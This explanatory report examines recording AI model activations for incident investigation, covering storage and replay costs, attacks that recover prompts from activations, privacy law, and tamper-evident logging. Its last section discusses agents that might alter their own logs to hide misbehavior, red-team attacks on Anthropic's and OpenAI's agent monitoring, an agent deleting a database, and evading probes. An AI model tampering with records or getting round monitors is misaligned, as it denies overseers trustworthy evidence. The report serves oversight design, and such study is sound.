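The server has to copy each activation out of the GPU's memory before storing it, and a careless design can slow the model more than the storage bill would suggest. For *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) recorded 11 open models as they solved 1,500 programming, mathematics and logic problems, usually five times each. They saved the residual stream at only five layers and every tenth token, which took about three terabytes. Generating text while saving the activations used the most computing, because the saving "slowed generation substantially", and the work took between several weeks and several months. Saving every token would have taken roughly ten times as much space, and saving every layer as well would have multiplied that by another 6 to 13, depending on the model.

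The slowdown from recording depends heavily on the software. Researchers usually capture activations with hooks, small pieces of code that run whenever a layer finishes. A hook typically makes the GPU wait while the data moves to the computer's main memory. It also interrupts an optimization in which the GPU runs a long sequence of operations without returning to the main processor between them.

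*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a tool that avoids both problems. When a layer finishes, the GPU copies the activation to a reserved area of its own memory, which is very fast, and continues running the model. A separate process moves the copies to main memory in the background. With seven capture points in every layer, DMI-Lib slowed batch processing by 0.4–6.8% on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 34–60% for ordinary hooks. In a live service that saved every layer's output, DMI-Lib added about 6% overhead on average under moderate load. A rival tool made users wait 10 to 15 times as long as normal for the first token, even at one request per second.

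DMI-Lib's main tests moved the data only as far as main memory. In a separate test, writing it to a database on disk took another 4.9%. DMI-Lib also uses some GPU memory, which in one setup reduced the number of requests the server could handle at once from 124 to 116.

Background copying works only while the connection out of the GPU can keep up. A model produces activations fastest when it is reading, because it processes many tokens at once. At 11,000 tokens per second, a GPU running Qwen3-8B would produce about 90 megabytes per second for one layer and 3.2 gigabytes per second for all of them. When Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 capture points in a small model, including the bulky attention patterns, a reading-only test took roughly seven to eight times as long. A larger buffer only postponed the slowdown. They could avoid most of it by leaving some requests unrecorded, which reduced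 the extra time in one test from 692% to 56%. An operator might accept such gaps for research, but they would be worse in an incident recorder because they would appear when the system was busiest. Agents would often cause this load, since they spend much of their time reading long tool results.

Recording should add proportionally less overhead in larger models. The computation for each token grows with the number of layers and the square of the width, while the data from all layers grows with the number of layers and the width. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the computation but only doubles the data. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) reported a pattern consistent with this for a system that checked activations on the GPU without exporting them. With 32 requests at a time and a set of checks running, a 4-billion-parameter model ran at 96.4% of its normal speed, and models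 of 8 to 32 billion parameters ran at 98.6–99.4%. Moving the same checks to the CPU slowed the 4-billion-parameter model to 35–49% of its normal speed.

Even a small record can take extra time and memory to capture. Capturing the 64-number vectors that Zhao and colleagues use to detect wrong answers made generation 9.8% slower and took 3.8 gigabytes of extra GPU memory. Much of this overhead may come from unoptimized research code.

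Slower generation costs money because the company needs more GPUs to do the same work. If running the model costs $1 per million tokens, the company's agents cost $150,000 a month, and a 6% slowdown adds about $9,000 a month. That is less than the archive bill for one full layer but far more than the bill for any of the summaries.

Encryption and indexing should add less. Encrypting a file barely changes its size, and modern processors have built-in instructions that make it fast, so most of the cost is in managing the keys. An index has to label each vector with its run, token, layer and model version. A 16-byte label would add 0.1% to a 16 KiB vector but would be eight times the size of a two-byte probe score. A recorder should therefore store scores in token order with one label per run. It should also pack many runs into each file, because cloud providers charge for every request. Lieberum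 and colleagues used files of 10 to 20 gibibytes.

### Replaying one incident

Replaying a 5-million-token run takes relatively little computation because the model only has to read the saved text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a paper on how soon reasoning models decide to use a tool, recovers activations this way, with one pass through each finished transcript.

*Cache the Encoder Within* gives a speed for this kind of reading. A single RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, took about 0.7 seconds to process a document of roughly 8,000 tokens with Qwen3-8B, or about 11,000 tokens per second. At that speed, 5 million tokens would take about eight minutes. Assuming the card rents for $1 an hour, the replay would cost about 13 cents. The 80-layer model has eight to nine times as many parameters, so its replay should cost about $1.10 if the cost rises in proportion to the number of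 parameters.

This estimate assumes that the run consists of separate stretches of about 8,000 tokens. Longer stretches cost more per token because the attention computation for each token covers more earlier text, so a real agent's context could make the replay several times as expensive. The company also has to keep the weights, but storing 141 gigabytes would cost only about $3 a month. Paying engineers to set up the old software would probably cost more than the GPU time.

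Let S be the cost of storing one run's activations, R the cost of replaying it, and n the average number of times that investigators will replay each run. Storing is cheaper when

n > S / R.

The table shows where the two options cost the same for the 80-layer model when R is $1.10. It leaves out the slowdown and the retrieval fees, both of which would make storing more expensive.

| Record | Cost of storing one run | Replays per run at which the costs are equal |
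|---|---|---|
| 64-number projection, six months, archive | $0.004 | 0.0035 (one run in about 290) |
| One layer, 4-bit, six months, archive | $0.14 | 0.12 (one run in eight) |
| One layer, 16-bit, six months, archive | $0.49 | 0.44 (nearly half of all runs) |
| One layer, 16-bit, 30 days, ordinary storage | $1.72 | 1.6 |
| All layers, 16-bit, six months, archive | $39 | 35 |

Real incident rates seem to be far below these levels. Anthropic's July 2026 search found three serious incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, or one in 47,000, and ordinary work probably causes them less often. At that rate, the expected cost of replay is about 0.002 cents per run, and storing one full layer in the archive costs about 20,000 times as much. Even if every replay cost ten times the estimate, storage would still cost about 2,000 times as much.

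Investigators will also want to replay other runs as controls. If they used 1,000 controls for each incident, they would replay about 2% of all runs. Storing a full layer would still cost more than replaying, even at 4 bits, but storing random projections would cost less. But the projections could substitute for replaying only if investigators needed nothing more precise.

Storing activations can cost less than replaying runs when someone wants to search all of them. Suppose the company wants to apply a new probe to all 180,000 runs from the past six months. Replaying them would cost about $198,000. Storing one full layer would have cost about $88,000, plus $37,000 to retrieve it. Storage would save even more on a second search if the company kept the retrieved copy.

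This largely explains why Google DeepMind saved its 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues trained many SAEs on the same activations, and calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage looks more expensive in the table, at $1.72, because Amazon's ordinary price covers much more than the raw disk space that a large company needs for its own research. At the archive price, and without the 180-day minimum, 30 days of one layer would cost 8 cents, or about a fourteenth of a replay, which is consistent with their calculation. Even at that price, storing every run saves money only if somebody uses at least one in 14 of them.

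Researchers with smaller budgets have instead generated activations as needed. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes training 256 SAEs this way on an 8-billion-parameter model. Saving the activations in advance would have required about two terabytes of disk space and a read speed of at least 500 megabytes per second. But without saved activations, training several SAEs on the same layer meant computing the same activations again.

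In an investigation, either option is likely to cost much less than the analysis. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 of credits to study 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion. Replaying 1,300 runs at $1.10 each would cost about $1,400. OpenAI's sealed model was presumably larger, but replaying its runs would cost as much as the analysis only if each run cost nearly 300 times as much.

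Cost alone therefore gives a company almost no reason to store activations for runs it can replay. The better reason to store them is that the company might be unable to replay a run, for example because the model is sealed or the hardware had a fault. Whether this is worth doing depends on the cost, which a company can make very small by saving activations for fewer tokens.

### The price of a smaller recorder

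*STONIC* (2026), a method for studying the values that language models express, saves only four vectors from each layer per response. Three come from the last token of the prompt and the first and last tokens of the output, and the fourth is an average over the whole output. The software updates the average as the model writes, so the record doesn't grow with the response. For the 80-layer model, this would take about 5 megabytes per response. This method would suit short conversations better than long agent runs, where an average could easily hide a brief but important signal.

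The minimum set proposed earlier saves two layers at the end of each instruction and tool result and just before each action. Suppose this comes to one token in 200, or 25,000 tokens in a 5-million-token run. That is generous, since Mythos 5's long attack on PyPI involved fewer than 1,900 actions. The vectors would then take up about 820 megabytes per run. For the company with 1,000 runs a day, the monthly bill at $0.023 per gigabyte would be:

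| Part of the record | Data stored | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from every run, kept for seven days | 5.7 TB | $132 |
| Vectors from a random 1% of runs, kept for six months | 1.5 TB | $34 |
| Tokens from every run, kept for six months | 2.7 TB | $62 |
| One output probability per token, kept for six months | 1.8 TB | $41 |

The total is about $270 a month, compared with $619,000 for keeping the same two layers for every token of every run for six months in ordinary storage. Keeping the vectors from one more suspicious run would cost about two cents a month. Recording for the public service would cost only about $50,000 a month, although its traffic would include more short conversations and might require saving a higher share of tokens.

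Recording a mixture-of-experts model would cost more, because a reliable replay also needs the router's choices, which took 1,536 bytes per token in the earlier example. Keeping six months of these choices in ordinary storage would cost the company nearly $30,000 a month, more than 100 times as much as everything else in the minimum set. If each layer has at most 256 experts, each choice fits in one byte, which cuts the cost to about $7,700 a month, or $340 in the archive.

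For a model without experts, the slowdown would probably cost more than the storage. *Language Model Security Modules* found that running probes on the GPU reduced speed by 0.5–2.1% in its most closely matched comparison. Copying out the activations for one token in 200 should add little to that slowdown. At $1 per million tokens, a slowdown of this size would cost the company $750 to $3,150 a month.

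## What would the records reveal about users and about the model?

Researchers have recovered whole prompts from saved activations, which the model computes from the user's words. A company should therefore treat an activation record as roughly as sensitive as the conversation it came from, even though nobody can understand the record by looking at it.

An intruder who gets both the activations and the transcript can read the transcript directly. Recovering text from the activations becomes a problem when the company deletes the text but keeps the activations, gives an outside auditor only the activations, or has promised not to store the text.

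### Recovering the text

Early evidence came from embeddings, single vectors that search software uses to compare the meanings of texts. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) describes a program that recovers text from its embedding by guessing the text, computing the guess's embedding, and using the result to improve the guess. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) warns that organizations that store only embeddings to comply with data minimization policies may still be keeping recoverable text.

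For language models, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer trained in the usual way gives every prompt a different final activation, with probability 1. Take two prompts, s and s′, and let r(s, θ) be the final activation for s when the model has weights θ. The squared distance between the two activations is

D(θ) = ‖r(s, θ) − r(s′, θ)‖².

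The operations in a transformer are smooth enough that D must be zero either for all possible weights or only on a set of weights with no volume, as a line has no area. Some weights make D positive, which rules out the first case. Training starts from random weights, which have no chance of landing in that set, and the researchers show that ordinary training steps don't move them into it. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so they also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

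The SIPIT algorithm recovers the text from the model's weights and one layer's vector for every token. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces it. The second vector depends on the first two tokens, but the first is already known, so the algorithm again has to find only one. For T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V attempts instead of Vᵀ. SIPIT tries the most promising tokens first, and on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

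Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It recovered content words almost perfectly and made most of its errors on common function words, which is worse for privacy than the reverse. An attacker can also tell when the method has made a mistake, because the recomputed activations stop matching the stolen ones.

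Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, studied much longer prompts in a situation close to an incident investigation. Their attacker is an outside safety auditor who is allowed to examine activations and secretly keeps a copy. Even without the weights, an auditor can obtain activations for their own texts and use them to train a second model that translates activations back into text.

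| Study | What the attacker had | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* | One embedding, and use of the embedding model | 32 tokens | 92% recovered exactly |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Every token's vector at one layer of GPT-2, and the weights | 20 tokens | 100% recovered exactly |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Every token's last-layer vector from GPT-2, and the weights | 10 tokens | 66.9% recovered exactly, or 97.5% with a wider search |
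| Dong, Meng and colleagues | Middle-layer vectors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the weights | One medical prompt of 4,112 tokens | 87 out of 100 for matching tokens |
| Dong, Meng and colleagues | Middle-layer vectors from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, without the weights | Long mental health and coding prompts | 91 out of 100 for mental health, 60 for coding |

With access to the model weights, Dong, Meng and colleagues never recovered a long prompt word for word from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One typical error turned "friend" into "boyfriend". They recovered 50–64% of long coding prompts exactly from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialized in programming. Without the weights, coding prompts were harder to recover, probably because the attack depended on having similar text to train on.

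All these attacks on language models used a vector for every token, whereas the minimum set proposed earlier stores vectors for only about one token in 200. Nikolaou and colleagues note that a single final vector contains enough information in principle to recover the exact text, but they leave finding an efficient method to future work. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) trains a model for the easier task of reconstructing a prompt's meaning from one vector.

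A single saved vector also lets someone check guesses about the text. Suppose a hospital's letters are identical except for the patient's name. Someone with the model's weights could run the letter with 10,000 different names and see which one reproduces the saved vector. Recording fewer tokens therefore gives some protection against someone who doesn't know the text, but much less against someone who already knows most of it.

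### Compressed vectors, noise and scores

*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) compares ways of protecting activations that a phone sends to a server after running a model's first few layers. On medical text, an attacker's classifier identified 85.1% of tokens from unprotected activations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Keeping only the 256 principal components of each 4,096-number vector reduced this only to 82.6%. Light noise reduced it to 68.7%, heavy noise to 26.7%, and a method based on random projection to 12.6%.

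The protections in the last two results appear to work well for privacy, but they also made the model useless. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose from 17 to more than 4,000. A recorder could avoid this by applying the protections only to the stored copy. But the stored activations would then come from a model that was working normally, so a random projection might protect the text much less than the 12.6% suggests.

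Noorbakhsh and colleagues' own method trains small compression modules against an attacker. At the strongest setting, the attacker recovered 54–58% of specialized words, such as drug names, and 88–99% of common ones. Investigators may need the specialized details that the method removes. The researchers also found that a protection can appear to work without removing any information. One design cut the accuracy of the attacker it had trained against to about 50%, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85% of the tokens. A company that wants to call a record anonymized should test it with attackers that were not used to design the protection.

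A single probe score is too small to contain a conversation, but it can still be sensitive. If the score means "this user is asking about a serious medical problem" and the company stores it under an account number, the record reveals private information about the user even if nobody recovers any text.

The minimum set includes the probability of each token the model wrote, and these probabilities can also reveal the text itself. Someone who had the weights and knew the prompt could compute the probability of every possible first token and look for the recorded value. If that value is 0.83, only one token can match, because the probabilities add up to 1. They could add that token to the text and repeat the process for the next one. Less likely tokens would leave several candidates, but the later values would rule out most of the wrong ones. The company should therefore delete these probabilities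 whenever it deletes the transcript. Storing the probabilities of every possible token would be an even greater privacy risk, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that these too are different for every prompt.

### How a picture revealed the cockpit audio

In May 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) discovered that a record it had published was less safe to release than it had thought. UPS Flight 2976 had crashed just after takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, in 2025, killing 15 people. US law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio, so it published a transcript. It also published spectrograms, images that show the strength of each frequency in a recording over time, because its investigators were trying to identify a ringing sound.

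Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) describes what followed. Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, posted that the images might contain enough information to reconstruct the audio. John McElhone, who runs a turbine manufacturer and says he knows nothing about audio, reconstructed it in about ten minutes with an AI tool that wrote the code. He kept his version private, but other people posted theirs. According to Engadget's *People used AI to recreate the voices of pilots*, they recreated the audio from the last 30 seconds of the flight.

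The NTSB temporarily closed public access to all its investigation files. It later restored access to most of them, but 41 were still under review at the end of May. "Nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture," a spokesperson told KRDO. McElhone pointed out that the AI used existing methods and that a programmer could have done the same by hand, though much more slowly. AI mainly made the reconstruction easy enough for a stranger to try out of curiosity.

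The spectrograms seemed safe to publish because people can't hear the sound by looking at an image, but they contained most of the information in the sound. A company could make the same mistake by publishing a chart of activations in an incident report. Before publishing, it should estimate how much information the chart contains and try to reconstruct the text from it. Even if that attempt fails, someone could find a better method next year, and the company would be unable to recall copies of the chart, just as the NTSB could close its own files but couldn't recall copies of the spectrograms.

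### Inferences about the user

Activations can also reveal things that the user never wrote. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied the running state of hybrid models. They ran a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on comments by 300 synthetic authors and sampled 0.17% of the numbers in the state. A simple classifier, trained on other authors, estimated each author's age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The classifier also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always guessing the most common answer.

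Activations depend only on the text and the model's weights, so recording them adds no new information in a strict sense. Earlier research had also shown that language models can infer personal attributes from text alone. But with an activation record, the inference takes very little computation. A company with a suitable probe could estimate the age or health of millions of users without anyone reading a conversation. Some estimates would be wrong, and users would have no reason to suspect that the estimates existed.

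Private information can also remain in the state after the conversation changes topic. In another test, Fu and colleagues gave the model a private fact with four possible values, followed by 24 turns about public topics. Their classifier still identified the fact 42.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% in control conversations where they had replaced the fact.

### What providers promise to delete

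AI providers already limit how long they keep text, including text that passes through the APIs businesses usually use to connect their own software to a model. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for monitoring abuse, which can include prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for API inputs and outputs. Both companies make exceptions to meet legal requirements and prevent misuse.

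When Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. This suggests that it considers scores less sensitive than text. When consumers delete a chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, but if users allow their chats to be used to improve its models, it can keep de-identified data for up to five years. De-identifying activations would be much harder than de-identifying text, because nobody can simply find a name in a vector and delete it.

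Some business customers have zero data retention agreements. Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* not to store these customers' prompts or responses on a disk or other lasting storage, but it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

The two companies have since disagreed about whether this promise is compatible with their most capable models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic introduced a retention rule for Mythos-class models that also applies to customers with zero data retention. Business customers must now accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August, OpenAI kept the promise for its frontier models in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions,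 and said it was testing a system to detect them and send the company only a narrow safety signal.

Recording activations would conflict with zero data retention for customers who have it. Even if the provider had promised to delete only prompts and responses, keeping the activations would undermine that promise if it could recompute the prompts from them. If the provider didn't record these customers' activations, it would have neither activations nor a transcript to replay, and an investigation would depend on whatever the customer had saved.

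Recording ordinary API customers' runs would cause a milder conflict. Keeping a random 1% of those runs for six months, as in the minimum set, would require changing a promise to keep data for no more than 30 days.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. An AI company would find it hard to argue that the regulation doesn't cover a full activation record, because the company has the model's weights and labels every vector with the run it came from.

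Whether recorded activations count as personal data is largely untested in law. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerns training data, not activations computed from a particular user's prompt. They call activations "the prompt in disguise" and want the same obligations to apply to activations as to prompts. Their argument is strongest for a record that covers every token. A company that saved only a few vectors could argue that nobody was likely to recover the text, but it would still have to consider what a probe could infer about the user.

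If the GDPR does apply, several of its principles would affect the design of a recorder:

- **Purpose limitation.** A company that collects data to investigate incidents can't freely use it for something else. Schacht's recorder would serve both accountability and scientific research, so a company would need to justify each use. Training a new model on the records, or estimating users' ages for advertising, would be much harder to defend.
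- **Minimization.** A company should keep only what it needs. Since replay usually works, a regulator could reasonably ask why a company that has the transcript also stores activations. The random sample is especially awkward, because nearly all of it comes from people who had nothing to do with an incident, even though investigators need those runs as controls.
- **Erasure.** Each activation depends on all the earlier text, so deleting one message from a conversation leaves traces of it in every later vector. The company would have to delete those vectors too, or recompute them without the message.
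- **Access.** People can ask for a copy of their data, but a file of vectors would tell them nothing. An NLA could turn the vectors into sentences, but it might add false claims about the person. The company could also object that the vectors contain trade secrets, which the law allows it to take into account, though not as a reason to withhold everything.

Many of the people in the record would never have used the service. An assistant like Copilot reads emails from customers, colleagues and strangers, and the activations would contain information about all of them. These people can't easily ask the company to delete data they don't know it has.

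### What the developer would give away

AI developers have their own reasons to keep activations secret. The length of an activation vector reveals the model's width, and a full record also reveals the number of layers. Dong, Meng and colleagues showed that activations can also reveal a model's origins. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input, on activations from three open models. Each autoencoder rebuilt activations well if they came from descendants of the model it was trained on, but badly if they came from other models, so the researchers could identify a model's family almost perfectly. Identifying the family could embarrass a company that sells a lightly modified open model as its own. It could also help investigators, who might find the same fault in the original model.

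Some records would reveal parts of the weights. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final vector, h, by that token's row of the matrix W. If h has 4,096 numbers, so does the row, and someone who had the final vectors and that token's scores from 4,096 sufficiently different positions could solve a system of linear equations to find the row. The minimum set avoids this problem because it saves vectors only from earlier layers. But a rival could still use those vectors to train an imitation, and an attacker with a copy of the company's probes could practice evading them.

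The records can also expose confidential information from businesses that build products on the model. In Fu and colleagues' tests on a small Granite model, a classifier given 0.15% of the model's running state always identified which of four confidential response rules the model had received. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves even written reasoning out of its log, partly because of intellectual property and privacy concerns that apply at least as strongly to activations.

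### Ways to limit the exposure

The simplest protection is to delete activations quickly. Investigators lose little if the incident is obvious, but Anthropic found its 2026 incidents by searching old transcripts, and a buffer that held activations for only a few days would have already deleted the relevant ones. Deleting activations quickly is much easier to accept if the company keeps the transcript and the model for longer.

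A second option is to encrypt each user's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the user asks for deletion. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in backups and slow archives. It works only if the company creates each key independently. *Agent Flight Recorder* instead computes each event's key from a broader key, so that an auditor can open three events out of a thousand and no others. Destroying one event's key achieves nothing while the broader key exists, because anyone with the broader key can recompute the event's key. A court could also demand the broader key and open everything it covers.

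Destroying a key also destroys the evidence. A user who attacked someone through an AI agent would have good reason to request deletion, so a company would need a way to suspend deletion during an investigation. It would also have to track any copies investigators had already decrypted.

Investigators could instead work in a secure room, on the developer's computers, and take away only their findings. This protects users and the model, and it resembles METR's arrangement at OpenAI. But investigators would depend on the developer for access, time and software, and other researchers couldn't check their work. Someone would also have to check what leaves the room. The NTSB analyzes cockpit audio in a soundproof room in Washington, but the UPS recording still got out through files the NTSB published.

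Adding noise is less promising for investigating a single incident. On the small Granite model, Fu and colleagues' classifier identified a private fact 69–83% of the time without noise, 49–55% with moderate noise, and 37–42% with twice as much. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier is the same kind of tool as an investigator's probe, so noise that hides a user's illness will probably also hide whether an agent recognized a warning. Noise is better suited to research on thousands of runs, because the errors tend to cancel out in an average while each person's record remains hard to read.

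When a customer has zero data retention, the best option may be for the customer to keep the exact tokens and the provider to keep the model. If the provider needed to save router choices or a few activations, it could encrypt them with its own key and give the customer the file to store. That way the provider would keep none of the customer's data, and the file wouldn't reveal anything about the model to the customer. After an incident, they could combine what they had and replay the run. But this requires both to cooperate, and a customer whose own instructions caused the incident might want to get rid of the file.

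## How could an investigator know the record is complete and unaltered?

The people who hold the records of an incident are often the people those records could harm most. Suppose a company rents a model from its developer, and the company's agent deletes the orders_archive database. The company would like the record to show that it told the agent to preserve the database, and the developer would like it to show the opposite. An intruder who tricked the agent would want to remove the instruction they used. The agent may also be able to change files on the computer that stores its log.

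The company writes the instructions and usually keeps the tool logs. The developer runs the model, so it has the activations and can also compute new ones. An intruder typically controls one machine for a limited time and can't reach copies that the machine has already sent elsewhere.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) of METR argues that companies should plan for the agent itself to interfere with the record. Rein thinks current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers. The recent incidents left a lot of evidence in written reasoning and logs. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing its behavior three minutes later.

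A log is useful against a hostile agent only if the agent can't tamper with it. Rein recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted, and treating the systems that record and display it as security-critical infrastructure. The display systems matter because reviewers often rely on summaries instead of the raw log, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

Tests of monitoring systems support Rein's concern. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, and two testers, from METR and Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. The testers were skilled and were looking for weaknesses, so the results don't show that today's agents would find the same vulnerabilities.

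*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collects 23 experts' views on reporting security incidents. It warns that a compromised agent may manipulate its logs, and it calls the completeness of incident reports an open research question. It also says companies should keep a tamper-proof record of everything the agent read, because a malicious instruction may be in the agent's context only briefly.

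A sensible first step is to record tokens and activations on the server that runs the model and send them directly to a machine that the agent can't reach. This protects the record from the agent, but not from the developer, which owns both machines.

### A three-entry log

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same one.

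A toy version numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, adds up the letters in an entry and keeps the last two digits. The entry "keep" gives 11 + 5 + 5 + 16 = 37. The entry "peek" also gives 37, so replacing one with the other would go undetected, which is one reason this version is unsuitable for real records.

Multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7 before adding the new letters chains the entries. For example, a log might contain the company's instruction ("keep"), the agent's command ("delete") and the agent's final report ("done"). If someone at the developer later changes "keep" to "wipe", the company appears to have ordered the deletion.

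| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | keep: 37 | wipe: 53 |
| Command | 7 × 37 + 51 = 310, so 10 | 7 × 53 + 51 = 422, so 22 |
| Report | 7 × 10 + 38 = 108, so 08 | 7 × 22 + 38 = 192, so 92 |

If the forger changes only the word, the word no longer matches the stored 37. If the forger also replaces 37 with 53, the command's fingerprint stops matching, and then the report's does too. The forger therefore has to rewrite the rest of the chain, which is easy with access to the whole log. The new chain is just as consistent as the old one.

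A digital signature makes it harder to alter the record undetected. The recorder signs the final fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the secret key can't sign the fingerprint of an altered record, but the developer can because it has the key.

Someone outside the company has to hold the original fingerprint to protect the record from the developer. If the recorder sends 08 to a regulator or the customer when the run ends, the developer can't later present a log that ends in 92. The outsider doesn't need to see the log. With a real hash function, the fingerprint reveals almost nothing about a long log, though someone could use it to check guesses about a short one.

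The deposit also shows when the end of the log is missing. Without its last entry, the log ends in 10 and otherwise looks valid. The outsider would know that something was missing but couldn't recover it from the number 08. Write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date, helps because it preserves the entries themselves.

| Tool | What it detects or prevents | What it misses |
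|---|---|---|
| Hash of each entry | A changed entry whose stored hash is still the original | Someone who replaces both the entry and its hash |
| Hash chain | Entries changed, removed or reordered in the middle | A missing ending, or a chain that someone has rewritten |
| Signature | Changes by someone without the key | Changes by whoever holds the key |
| Fingerprint deposited with an outsider | Any later change to the entries it covers | Changes made before the deposit |
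| Write-once storage | Changes and deletions during the protected period | Changes made before the entries reach it |

None of these tools can detect an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it. If the recorder wrote "wipe" when the company had said "keep", every check would pass. The tools also can't detect that an event was never recorded. If the agent deleted the database through a connection that the recorder didn't cover, the log would go from "keep" to "done", and its fingerprints, 37 and 97, would still be valid.

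Investigators can find some of these problems by comparing records from different parties. The company and the developer both handle the text of each request, so each could deposit a hash of it. If one of them later changed its copy, the deposits would show which copy was original. The database server might have its own record of the deletion. These comparisons work best when the parties have different interests, since two parties who agree to lie can deposit the same false record.

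### Two designs for audit records

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines most of these tools. For each action, it records eight kinds of information, including what the model proposed, which safety rules checked it, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. It then chains the events with SHA-256 hashes.

The software also groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree. It hashes each event, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. An auditor can use about seven hashes from the tree to confirm that one event belongs to the batch without seeing the other 99. The software chains the roots together and posts them to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite.

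The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the software had to prepare a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. Posting the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary blockchain, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

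Most AI companies probably don't need a blockchain. The paper acknowledges that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on a neutral outsider. A blockchain is more useful when two companies have a dispute and haven't already agreed on anyone to trust.

The researchers tested four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

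| Tampering | Detected with the chain only | With Merkle trees added | With the blockchain added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second, conflicting log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% figures understate the chain's reliability. The chain missed only the change to the last event, which no later event could expose, and that event happened to be one of the ten positions. The 100% figures mostly confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts if the original roots survive, so they are also not error rates in the usual sense.

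Someone who takes over the machine before it posts a batch's root could change the events in that batch. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of activity exposed. Batches of ten reduce that to ten seconds but raise the cost to about $23 per 100,000 events. Investigators can't trust any entries made after a full takeover.

An intruder could also cut off the end of the log. Investigators would then need a copy on another machine to recover any of the missing text and to detect missing events that no posted root covers. The researchers explicitly don't promise completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. They suggest that secure hardware could eventually prove that every tool call went through an unmodified recorder, but they haven't built this.

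Nearly all the tests used synthetic agent activity. The exceptions were a speed test on five real coding runs, with 38 events in total, and 100 transactions on a test blockchain. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform with thousands of agents during a real emergency.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident record of a model's history, from its training data to its deployment. Small programs called emitters report events to a store that accepts only additions, and auditors search the store through a separate interface. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was running, which prompt template it used, who approved it and whether anyone had made an emergency change.

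The two designs complement each other. In the database example, *Agent Flight Recorder* would show which command the agent ran, and the audit trail would show who approved letting that version of the agent delete things. Neither design stores activations, but the audit trail would also identify the weights and settings investigators need for a replay.

### Checking activations against the model

An investigator with the model's weights and the transcript's tokens can recompute some of the activations and compare them with the saved ones, a check that ordinary log entries don't allow. To pass this check, a forger who changes a word early in the transcript also has to replace the later activations.

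A random sample of a few hundred activation vectors would probably expose a record in which 1% are false, so investigators don't need to check every vector. But random checks could easily miss a single forged run, so investigators should always check the run they are investigating.

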